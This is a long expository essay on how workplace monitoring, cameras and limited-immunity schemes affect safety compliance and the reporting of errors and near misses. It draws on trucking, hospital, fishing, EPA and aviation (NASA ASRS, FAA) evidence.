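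The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found similar improvements. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes one of its studies, in which a vendor first fitted monitors to oil-field workers' pickups without telling them, so researchers could see how they normally drove. After the company revealed the monitors and coached the drivers, speeding fell by 60 per cent and aggressive driving by 50 per cent. Because the two changes came together, the figures don't show how much each contributed. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that in another of the institute's trials, serious safety events fell by 64 per cent at one fleet and 37 per cent at another during nine months of monitoring. They remained well down in the two months after the researchers removed the system.

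The American occupational safety institute NIOSH concludes that in-vehicle monitoring can reduce risky driving when supervisors use the video for coaching, but it still asks whether drivers who brake hard more often have more crashes. People who only want a good reading can also fool a sensor easily. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier study of ambulance drivers, some of whom may have fastened their seat belts behind their backs.

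### Improving what the device records

Monitoring truck drivers' working hours is a clearer case of people meeting a standard without becoming safer. In December 2017 the US government began requiring nearly all large trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record drivers' hours and are much harder to falsify than a paper logbook. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

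Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied how the federal electronic logging device mandate affected safety, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small carriers, which had mostly waited for the mandate, with eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations but 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among independent owner-operators and by 9 per cent among carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to the university's other summary, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device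 Mandate, Study Finds*.

Stricter enforcement made drivers follow the hours rule more closely. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst hours violations fell by roughly 36 per cent shortly after the mandate, and by more than 50 per cent once regulators enforced it strictly. But the devices did not change drivers' pay or the length of their routes. A driver who averages 55 miles an hour, for example, needs 12 hours for a 660-mile trip, one more than the rule allows. The driver could hide the extra hour in a paper log, but with an electronic log has to average 60 miles an hour or arrive a day late. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott said that drivers had to work faster because the mandate had reduced their productivity.

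These results cover both rule-breaking and safety, and they don't depend on drivers reporting anything themselves. The finding on hours is firmer than the finding on crashes. Small and large carriers may have differed that year for other reasons, such as changes in demand for their services, and the data end less than nine months after the mandate began. In one summary, the university says only that small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen. Even so, the rule did not produce the early reduction in crashes that the government expected. Like an injury bonus, it improved one figure without necessarily making the work safer.

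Hand washing in hospitals raises a different problem, because the gain depended on continued monitoring. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed 71 units at 42 hospitals for more than three years. Staff wore radio badges that showed whether they used a soap or sanitiser dispenser when they entered a patient's room. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports that compliance rose from an average of about 40 per cent before the badges to about 55 per cent. The badges probably caused the rise, because staff without them did not change their habits, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, and the units introduced them at different times.

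Units where staff already washed their hands more often gained the most, so the badges helped least where patients were most exposed. Use of the dispensers rose until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above its level before monitoring began. The researchers estimated that, at that rate of decline, the gain would take ten years to disappear.

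Some hospitals stopped using the badges when budgets ran out, typically after a year, but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. RFID Journal reports that average compliance in these units was 46 per cent before monitoring and 44 per cent after it ended. UCLA Anderson Review reports a steeper drop, from 35 dispenser uses a day to 28.4. Staats and colleagues suggest that the badges had crowded out people's own reasons for washing their hands. Staff may also have concluded that managers no longer cared. Only about a dozen units stopped, though, and hospitals short of money may have cut other things that affect hygiene.

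The badges measured whether staff followed a rule, but not infections or how thoroughly people washed. Managers received each person's compliance rate, but the researchers did not know whether managers used the rates to coach, reward or discipline staff.

Coached drivers kept their overall improvement after the feedback ended, but gains in hand washing and seat-belt use did not last. This is possibly because coaching can teach drivers lasting skills, such as spotting hazards and leaving more space. Everyone already knows how to fasten a belt or press a dispenser, so monitoring adds only a reason to do it.

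### What workers hide from observers

Constant observation can also lead people to hide useful knowledge. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a 14,000-worker plant in China owned by one of the world's largest mobile phone makers. Managers could see across the whole factory floor, and whiteboards showed each line's hourly output. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers at the plant knew who the students were.

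The students' new colleagues taught them faster ways to do their jobs, and told them to switch back to the official method whenever a manager or customer came near. The open floor made this easy, because workers could see visitors coming and tell their rank from the colour of their hats. During visits, surplus workers waited in a rest area, and people who normally wore one glove, or gloves with the fingertips cut off, put on a full pair. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and one student noticed that the person filling in the whiteboard always wrote 240 units, apparently without counting.

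Explaining a better method took time and could get workers into trouble, while hiding it let them meet their targets. They said that managers didn't understand the job and would demand data that nobody on the line had. Fear of severe punishment doesn't explain the hiding, since workers received a flat rate for each shift and the students saw managers give only a few warnings.

Bernstein then hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines. Over the next five months, those lines' average output rose from 216 defect-free data cards an hour to 240, while the comparison lines stayed at about 218. Bernstein's estimates of the gain range from about 7 to 12 per cent, depending on how the analysis treats differences between lines. The night shift believed that the curtains were there for the day shift, yet its output also rose, so the workers were probably not just responding to special attention.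 The curtains hid how people worked, but managers could still follow output electronically.

The experiment measured performance, so it gives only indirect evidence about safety. A curtain that lets workers try a faster way of applying stickers would also let them skip a safety check. Workers said their shortcuts caused no safety problems, but nobody outside the line could check this while the shortcuts were hidden. One operator thought the glove rule was for show and may have been right, but managers could not learn whether workers needed gloves when workers wore them only for visits.

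Monitoring may also make people behave worse in general. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, found across two studies that monitored employees were more likely to cheat on a test, steal equipment or deliberately work slowly. They argue that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct. Tech Newsday's *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (2022) reports that feeling fairly treated reduced the effect.

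These are measures of rule-breaking, and theft is a poor guide to whether someone will skip a safety check. The proposed explanation could matter more for reporting. A worker who reports a near miss that no camera caught is acting on a sense of responsibility, because nobody could have made them report it. If monitoring weakens that sense, it could reduce reporting even where managers never punish anyone. This is a guess, because Thiel and colleagues studied misconduct, not reporting.

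### The average effect

Most workplace monitoring has little effect on performance in either direction. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples and found these correlations with electronic monitoring:

- performance: −0.01
- counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberately slow work: 0.09
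- stress: 0.11
- job satisfaction: −0.10

A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in misconduct, so the strong reaction that Thiel and colleagues describe is not typical.

A second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* by Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), also found no link between monitoring and performance. It combined data on more than 23,000 people and found that every type of monitoring tended to increase stress, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. König (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* and also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral. König told Scientific American that people often improve briefly and then return to their routines, and pointed to growing evidence that police body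 cameras don't change behaviour much in the long run.

An average effect near zero can include workplaces where monitoring helps and others where it does harm. *The Invisible Eye?* found that staff in two call centres handled calls better when their work was assessed more often. An Australian mining company said that headbands that detect fatigue from brainwaves helped it cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero, according to Scientific American, but this is one company's experience, without a comparison group. A GAO review described in HCAMag's *Is it worth it?* found that digital surveillance can reduce injuries but can increase them when employers use it to enforce productivity targets. Workers racing to meet a target skip breaks and take more risks, much as truck drivers did when they had to fit the same route into fewer hours.

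This research almost never measures near-miss reporting. It was not among the four outcomes Siegel and colleagues examined, which they chose because researchers had studied those most often. The inspection studies and the trials of cameras, logging devices and badges did not count near-miss reports either. The evidence therefore can't show whether a camera that halves risky driving also makes drivers stop reporting a dangerous junction on their route.

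### Coaching or discipline

An employer can use the same recording for coaching, to help the person work more safely, or for discipline, to decide on warnings, pay or dismissal. A clip of a driver looking at a phone could lead to a private conversation or to dismissal, and drivers will consider which is more likely when they decide whether to mention a near miss that the camera did not catch.

A driver who admits to that near miss loses little under coaching and may get help, but under discipline the admission adds to the evidence against them. Discipline can still make people follow the rule that an employer is checking, as the fall in hours violations shows. But it also gives people a reason to hide whatever the equipment misses, and to make up for lost time in ways it doesn't record. Direct evidence on reporting comes mainly from the survey of apprentice carpenters, who described less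 reporting on sites that disciplined people for being injured.

Who is penalized also matters. Cal/OSHA's inspectors acted against employers, who could repair a machine or change a procedure. Workers lost nothing when an inspector found a missing machine guard, so they had no reason to conceal it, although their employer might have. Truck drivers who owned their vehicles faced the penalty for exceeding the hours limit themselves, and they still earned more by driving more miles.

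People react worse to monitoring when their manager can see the data. FAU's *Article published* (2025) summarises an experiment by Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and colleagues, in which 886 people read descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers had access to the data, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, were more anxious about being judged and were less willing to accept the system, though they were reacting to imagined workplaces. Managers need to see some of the data to coach anyone, so a workable system has to limit what they see and how they use it. In Bell and colleagues' trial, supervisors agreed not to look at video from outside the coaching periods and held their meetings where co-workers couldn't overhear. Airlines that analyse flight data make similar promises to their pilots.

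Explaining the system helps too. Ravid and colleagues found that people who understood how their employer was monitoring them, and what it would do with the data, were more satisfied and felt more fairly treated. The reason managers give can also affect performance. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing platform Upwork. Top performers' productivity fell by almost 20 per cent when they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software but weren't told why they had been given the choice. It did not fall when they were told the choice was a reward for good work.

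There is much less evidence on whether giving workers a say helps. An operator suggested the curtains in the phone factory, and they worked, but the experiment only compared lines with and without curtains, so it didn't test whether workers' ideas work better than managers' ideas. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor, told HCAMag that employers often introduce these systems without meaningful feedback from the staff who know the job best.

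Only one recent experiment directly compares monitoring with a just culture, a policy that does not punish honest mistakes people report but still punishes recklessness and deliberate harm. Bazzucchi (2025), in *Just Culture versus Technological Monitoring*, gave 206 industrial workers written descriptions of two approaches to safety. One relied on a device that monitors the wearer's brain or nervous system, and the other on managers who emphasised fairness, accountability and learning. Workers judged the managers' approach more reliable and effective, and said they would be more likely to follow its rules and volunteer for safety activities. The device raised more privacy concerns and caused more stress.

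The comparison favours just culture because a description of fair managers is appealing, and a device that reads brain signals is more intrusive than a dashboard camera or a badge. The workers were also saying what they would do in an imaginary plant, where they had no mistake of their own to report and no manager who might punish them. Bazzucchi recommends combining technology with fair management instead of choosing between them.

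## When does a higher chance of detection make people report?

Monitoring can also give people a reason to speak up. A forklift driver who dents a rack may say nothing if nobody saw it, but may report it first if a supervisor is likely to find it on video. Whether cameras raise or lower reporting depends on how much they increase the chance that someone will discover an unreported event, and on how they change what happens to people who report.

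### The reporting condition

Suppose a worker has had an accident, knows it and is deciding whether to report it. Reporting has costs, such as half an hour of forms, an awkward interview or a lost bonus. It may also bring benefits, such as medical treatment or a repaired machine. Silence costs nothing unless someone finds out. A worker who weighs all this up will report if

cost of reporting − benefit of reporting < chance of detection × penalty for silence

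The left side is the net loss from reporting, and the right side is the worker's expected penalty for keeping quiet.

For a higher chance of detection to make people report, they must fare better by reporting than by getting caught. If a manager gives the same written warning to a worker who admits a mistake and to one who hid it, a worker who reports accepts a certain warning in place of a possible one. Raising the chance of detection then does little to increase reporting until detection is almost certain, unless reporting brings some other benefit.

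The idea comes from the economics of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Suppose the fine for an illegal discharge is $10,000 and inspectors catch one polluter in ten, so a polluter pays $1,000 on average. If the regulator lowers the fine to just under $1,000 for anyone who confesses, polluters do slightly better by confessing. Polluting still costs them almost as much, so the offer barely weakens deterrence.

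Kaplow and Shavell show that such a scheme has two advantages over one without self-reporting. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who report themselves, and offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The scheme still depends on detection, because no polluter would pay even a small fine to confess if inspectors never caught anyone. If inspectors caught four in ten polluters, the regulator could charge almost $4,000 for a confession and polluters would still come forward.

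Later models, which Stafford (2007) reviews in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, add a benefit and a risk. Robert Innes showed that self-reporting leads to more clean-up, because people who stay silent repair the damage only if they are caught. But if the penalty for confessing is much lower than the expected penalty for staying silent, people may take less care to avoid causing damage. That risk is greatest for deliberate violations. An employer who mainly wants to hear about honest mistakes can be more lenient, because the threat of punishment is less effective at preventing them.

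### How one camera can raise and lower reporting

The same cameras can encourage people to report one kind of event and hide another. In a hypothetical warehouse, the penalty for silence is 10 and the benefit of reporting is 1, in arbitrary units. The downside of reporting is 3 for an injury and 0.5 for a near miss. Managers detect 10 per cent of unreported injuries and 2 per cent of unreported near misses.

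The company then installs cameras, which raise the chance of detecting an injury to 40 per cent because a fall is easy to see on video. The cameras don't help detect near misses, since a load that almost slipped looks much like one that didn't. Managers also start to review the footage after every report, and may see the reporter breaking an unrelated rule. This adds 1.5 to the harm a worker faces from reporting anything.

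| Event | Net cost of reporting | Expected penalty for silence | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, before cameras | 3 − 1 = 2 | 10% × 10 = 1 | Hide |
| Near miss, before cameras | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | Report |
| Injury, with cameras | 3 + 1.5 − 1 = 3.5 | 40% × 10 = 4 | Report |
| Near miss, with cameras | 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | Hide |

Suppose the warehouse has 10 injuries and 100 near misses a year. Before the cameras, managers learned of one injury and every near miss. With the cameras, they learn of all 10 injuries but only two near misses. Recorded injuries rise tenfold and recorded near misses fall by 98%, although the work is as dangerous as before. The company now has an accurate injury count, but it no longer learns of most of the near misses that served as early warnings.

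Monitoring pushes people towards reporting an event when

rise in the chance of detection × penalty for silence > rise in the cost of reporting

For injuries, the left side is 30 per cent of 10, or 3, which exceeds the added burden of 1.5. For near misses it is zero, so any added burden makes people less likely to report them, even if nobody is punished for a near miss.

If the company made reviews less unpleasant, so that each added less than 0.7 to the burden of reporting, workers would still report both near misses and injuries. It could also keep the reviews as they are and reward near-miss reports, provided the reward was worth more than 0.8. Harsher punishment is a poor substitute because the penalty for silence would have to rise from 10 to more than 50 before a 2 per cent chance of detection made workers report near misses again.

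These figures are invented. Real workers differ, so near-miss reports would fall gradually rather than stop all at once. Researchers have not measured these quantities in a real warehouse, so nobody knows how large the drop would be.

### Rewarding only what managers can measure

Near-miss reporting can decline even if nobody fears the cameras. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is a teacher paid for pupils' test scores who neglects to foster curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

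The employer should therefore subtract the value of the displaced work when deciding how strongly to reward the measured task. Suppose an hour spent on the safety checks that managers count is worth 10 to a hospital, but takes an hour from following up near misses, which is worth 15. Any bonus for the checks then leaves the hospital worse off than paying a fixed salary. A fixed salary works only if staff do some of the unmeasured work without a reward, as Holmström and Milgrom assume.

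In the warehouse, a supervisor whose bonus depends on documenting every injury on video has less time to listen to someone describing a load that nearly fell. Similarly, truck drivers whose devices logged their hours kept to the limits on those hours but drove faster. The effect is weaker if one task helps with the other. For example, a supervisor who investigates injuries thoroughly may hear about near misses in the same conversations.

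### What the condition leaves out

People often report out of duty, without thinking about the penalty for silence. The condition can count duty as part of the benefit of reporting, but that benefit may shrink when managers start watching. In the warehouse, if the benefit fell from 1 to below 0.3, workers would hide near misses even if the cameras added nothing to the cost of reporting. Staats and colleagues suspected a similar effect when hand washing fell after hospitals withdrew the badges.

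Loyalty matters because a report often exposes someone else. A nurse who describes a near miss may have to say who prepared the syringe. The nurse may stay silent out of loyalty to that colleague, or report out of loyalty to the next patient. Cameras could make reporting easier, because the colleague has less reason to blame the nurse for revealing what the footage will show anyway.

Workers don't know the true chance of detection or the true consequences of reporting, so they act on what they have seen and heard, and their fear can be far out of proportion to the risk. One dismissal after an honest report may stop workers across a depot from reporting for years, even if managers treat the next fifty reporters well. Workers may also overestimate what a new camera can detect, then relax when nothing happens to them. An employer who bases penalties on actual detection rates can therefore get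 a response it didn't intend.

A promise of leniency encourages reporting only if people believe it. A company may say that it uses footage only for coaching, but workers who doubt this will see reporting as no less risky than before. Companies have the same doubt about governments' promises. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure* analysed nearly two dozen American enforcement actions over a decade and concluded that relying on the credit the Justice Department now promises for prompt disclosure may still be a gamble.

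The condition also applies only to events that people know about, so better cameras can't make anyone report a mistake they never noticed.

### Cameras on Australian fishing boats

Fishing offers an unusually direct test because the law requires skippers to report events that nobody ashore can see. Australian fishers must record in a logbook the fish they keep, the fish they throw back and any contact with a protected animal that injures, stresses or kills it. Honest entries can harm the whole fleet. After researchers found that gillnet boats off South Australia had under-reported such contacts with seals and sea lions, the fisheries authority closed waters around threatened sea lion colonies.

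In July 2015 the authority introduced cameras and sensors on boats in two fisheries, one that catches tuna and billfish on long lines of hooks and one that catches gummy shark in gillnets. Analysts ashore aimed to review 10 per cent of each boat's hauls, compare the footage with the logbook and send the skipper feedback. The rules on what to record had not changed. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, compared the first two years with cameras with the previous six, using only the 28 longline and 16 gillnet boats that fished in every year. Among the rates in the logbooks were these:

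| Logbook entry | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Target fish kept, per 1,000 hooks | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back, per 1,000 hooks | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Seabirds, per 1,000 hooks | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| Turtles, per 1,000 hooks | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Dolphins, per 1,000 metres of gillnet | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
| Seals and sea lions, per 1,000 metres of gillnet | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

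Reported seabirds rose ninefold, from about one for every 1.7 million hooks to one for every 185,000, and reported dolphins rose elevenfold. But there was little change in entries for the fish that boats kept, as the reporting condition predicts. Officials already checked those fish when boats landed, so cameras hardly raised the chance of catching a false entry.

Gillnet boats did not report more discards of fish other than gummy shark. This exception also fits the pattern, because skippers had little to lose by leaving those discards out, even though the cameras could see them. Six months after the cameras arrived, managers had told the industry that they would tolerate incomplete records of discards. For the first 10 months, these boats had to estimate only the weight of discarded fish, not count them. Managers had stressed dolphins and sea lions from the start, and entries for those animals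 rose sharply.

A pilot project in Palau suggests that skippers respond more to someone checking the logbook than to the camera. Eric Gilman and colleagues found no significant difference in the catches and discards reported by longline boats with and without cameras. Punishment was possible in principle, but nobody audited the logbooks at random or sent the boats feedback. Palau's fishery differs from Australia's in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

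The Australian study had no comparison group of similar boats without cameras, so reports may have risen because more animals were in the water. Emery and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Turtles, seabirds and dolphins breed too slowly to multiply several times over in a couple of years, and the boats' catches and fishing grounds had stayed much the same. Earlier evidence also points to concealment. In an Australian sardine fishery, skippers had reported only 3.6 per cent of the dolphins that independent observers saw encircled by nets. The exact increases are uncertain because contacts with protected animals are rare and the study covered few boats.

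The authority got this response without a formal scale of penalties for poor logbooks. Emery and colleagues recommend adding one, as a Canadian fishery has done, with penalties such as charging skippers for a full review of their footage or for an onboard observer. These might improve reporting further, but the Australian fisheries had not yet tested them.

The fisheries differed from the imaginary warehouse in two ways that favored reporting. Their cameras could record the events that skippers were supposed to report, whereas the warehouse cameras didn't capture near misses. The authority also chose hauls for review at random, so reporting a dolphin did not in itself lead to a review. An employer could likewise sample footage at random instead of pulling it after every report. The study can't show how monitoring affected the reporting of information that cameras missed, such as a skipper's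 explanation of why birds were taking the bait.

### Companies that report themselves

To encourage companies to report their own violations, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own checks and reports it promptly can escape the punitive part of the fine. This is a form of limited immunity, which spares people who promptly report an inadvertent breach some or all of the penalty. Aviation regulators offer something similar.

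According to Stafford, the company must disclose within 21 days, before any inspection has been announced, and normally correct the violation within 60 days. It can't use the policy for repeated violations or ones that caused serious harm. It must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rules, so that nobody gains by violating them on purpose and then confessing.

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Most research suggests that fear of detection encouraged them to do so. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities were also more likely to disclose if they were inspected frequently.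 Regulators therefore have to spend heavily on enforcement before companies come forward, which limits the saving that Kaplow and Shavell predicted.

By contrast, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with 551 that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. But many of the companies that were caught had probably been inspected, so the comparison could easily hide an effect of inspections on disclosure. Comparing disclosers with similar companies that had neither disclosed violations nor been caught would be more informative, although nobody knows which of those companies had violations to disclose.

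Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined the policy's early cases and found that companies typically disclosed minor violations. By Stafford's account of their figures, more than 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. The rule that companies must repay their savings even if they confess helps explain this. Suppose the punitive fine is $80,000 and a plant saved $500 by not filing a form. Confessing costs $500 and getting caught costs $80,500, so confessing is cheaper on average if the chance of detection is above 0.6 per cent. If the plant saved $20,000 by neglecting its equipment, the chance has to be above 20 per cent, even before counting the cost of repairs.

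Injured workers do the opposite and mostly hide minor injuries. The condition fits both patterns, because serious violations are often easier to conceal than serious injuries and can be expensive for a company to fix.

Companies can also avoid learning about their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for possible leaks, producing at least 4 million data points. A company has to look systematically to find the problems, but it may fear that its audit will lead a regulator to them. With more inspections, companies may therefore disclose more of the violations they already know about without looking for the rest.

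Disclosing a minor violation may even help a company hide a serious one. Stafford found that facilities that disclosed a violation were less likely to be inspected later. Suppose a plant has a serious violation that would cost it $1 million if inspectors found it, and disclosing a paperwork error cuts the chance of discovery from 20 to 10 per cent. The disclosure then saves the plant $100,000 on average. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected that some companies were using minor disclosures as "red herrings", though we can't tell what a company intended from the pattern of disclosures alone.

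Toffel and Short's later work is more encouraging. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), they examined facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that those that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement appeared only among facilities with clean past records, where regulators also reduced inspections. Regulators did not significantly reduce inspections at facilities with poor records. In the final version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the improvement justified the lighter enforcement.

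Stafford, by contrast, found that hazardous waste facilities with poor records gained the larger reduction in inspections. The two studies cover different laws and may both be right about their own inspectors. Inspecting plants with clean records less often frees inspectors to visit worse ones. But if a plant with a poor record can earn fewer inspections by disclosing paperwork violations, the chance of detection falls where the regulator most needs it.

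## Does protecting reporters from punishment bring more problems to light?

American aviation adopted limited immunity after a crash, two decades before the EPA did. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

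The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme to collect such warnings. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences. It recognised that people would be reluctant to tell it about their mistakes, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

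### How a report becomes a warning

Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics or anyone else can file a report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens next:

1. The reporter sends NASA a form, online or by post. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event.
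2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA can send an alert, without names, to the airport, manufacturer or FAA office responsible.
3. The analysts choose some reports for closer study, and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the reporter with a time stamp and keeps no copy. It also destroys the original report.
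5. The reports that analysts have studied closely go into a public database. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, so that other crews can learn from them.

NASA knows each reporter's identity for a short time, so the system is confidential but not anonymous. An anonymous form would protect reporters better, but analysts couldn't call the reporter to ask why a crew misread a chart. The analysts are mostly retired or working pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

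Many of the fixes are small. In 2023, for example, NASA sent an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge and move a painted X on closed pavement so that crews wouldn't mistake the area for a taxiway.

### What the immunity covers

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for their reports or use them to punish anyone. It also promises leniency if it learns of the same violation in another way, such as from radar. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

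- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip from NASA proves that a person filed a report. The finding of a violation stays on record even when the penalty is waived, so that person normally can't avoid another penalty this way for five years, though they can keep filing reports. Reports of crimes and accidents get neither anonymity nor the penalty waiver, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

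Monitoring makes this offer more attractive. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that radar may have recorded it, and can avoid the likely penalty by filing a report. Under the reporting condition, better radar should therefore lead to more reports. It may also increase the share of reports about mistakes that pilots think someone else has noticed.

### More reports, or fewer, as good news

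Early on, NASA received about 400 reports a month. In April 2026 it received 9,881, half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 52 alerts, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

These totals don't show whether flying has become safer or whether people have become more candid. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA calling the 2023 surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". But reports had fallen from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 2019 figure, so much of the surge probably came from the return of air traffic. Airlines can also forward reports from their internal systems, which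 adds to NASA's total even if people are no more willing to report problems.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, has treated a fall in reports as good news. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The review suggests seasonal effects and better safety as explanations, but allows that people may have become less likely to report. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Foundation calls the year's lower volume an encouraging sign and promises to check for "reporting fatigue". Totals from the two documents imply about 168 reports a month in the second half of 2025, so the decline did not continue.

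If more reports show a healthy culture and fewer reports show safer flying, no change in the number of reports would count as bad news. Finding out whether safety or people's willingness to report has changed requires a measurement that doesn't depend on reports.

### Recorders that protect the crew

Flight data monitoring gives airlines such a measurement. They routinely download data from aircraft recorders and use software to search every flight for events such as a hard landing or an approach that was too fast. Pilots can't choose which flights to disclose, so airlines restrict who can find out which crew was flying. In the usual American arrangement, only a "gatekeeper", normally from the pilots' union, can link the data to names. The gatekeeper can ask the crew what happened without telling their manager. Federal rules also stop the FAA from using data from approved programmes to punish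 pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Recorders and reports make up for each other's weaknesses. Recorder data might show that one approach in 20 to a particular runway is too fast, a rate that voluntary reports couldn't establish. If a pilot also reports that controllers keep aircraft high until the last few miles, which the recorder can't show, the airline knows how common the problem is and whom to ask for a change.

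Whether protecting reporters brings more problems to light depends on people making sense of the safety data and on crews trusting the airline with it. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which summarises a meeting of about 240 aviation professionals, says organisations are often "data rich and insight poor". It also warns that employees may lose trust if safety data looks like surveillance or managers use it for purposes other than safety.

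### Why controllers' recorded errors rose by half

American air traffic control combined automatic detection with protected reporting much later, and its earlier record was poor. Controllers must keep aircraft apart, usually by three miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically near airports. When a controller's mistake brings two aircraft closer than that, the FAA calls it an operational error. Nearly 300 airport facilities relied entirely on controllers to report these errors themselves.

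Mills (2013), in *Incident Reporting Systems*, explains that air traffic managers had reason to discourage error reports because their pay rises often depended on the number of errors at their facility. One official told Mills that a manager who had recorded nine errors against a limit of 10 would "make sure that nobody reports that 10th one". Investigators found in 2005 and again in 2008 that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility had concealed errors, for example by classifying them as pilots' mistakes. A senior FAA official told Paylor (2007) that the air traffic organisation had a very strong safety culture, while a union representative called it "a blame and punishment culture".

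The FAA changed how it handled air traffic errors in several ways within a few years. In July 2008 it launched the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which protects controllers from discipline for errors they report, except those involving gross negligence or illegal activity. In 2009 it removed controllers' names from mandatory error reports. It was also installing software near airports to detect aircraft that came too close together, which high-altitude control centres had already used for years.

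Recorded errors then rose 53 per cent, from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. ATSAP reports weren't included in the official count, but an official told Mills that the end of punishment had also made people more willing to file ordinary reports. If so, the FAA was seeing errors that people had previously hidden.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, was less sure, and said in early testimony to the Senate that it wasn't clear whether errors or reporting had increased. In further testimony, the inspector general accepted that the new software might explain part of the rise (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2012). But *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) concluded that actual errors had risen too. Its main evidence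 was that errors had grown by 39 per cent, from 353 to 489, at the high-altitude centres, where software had been detecting them all along.

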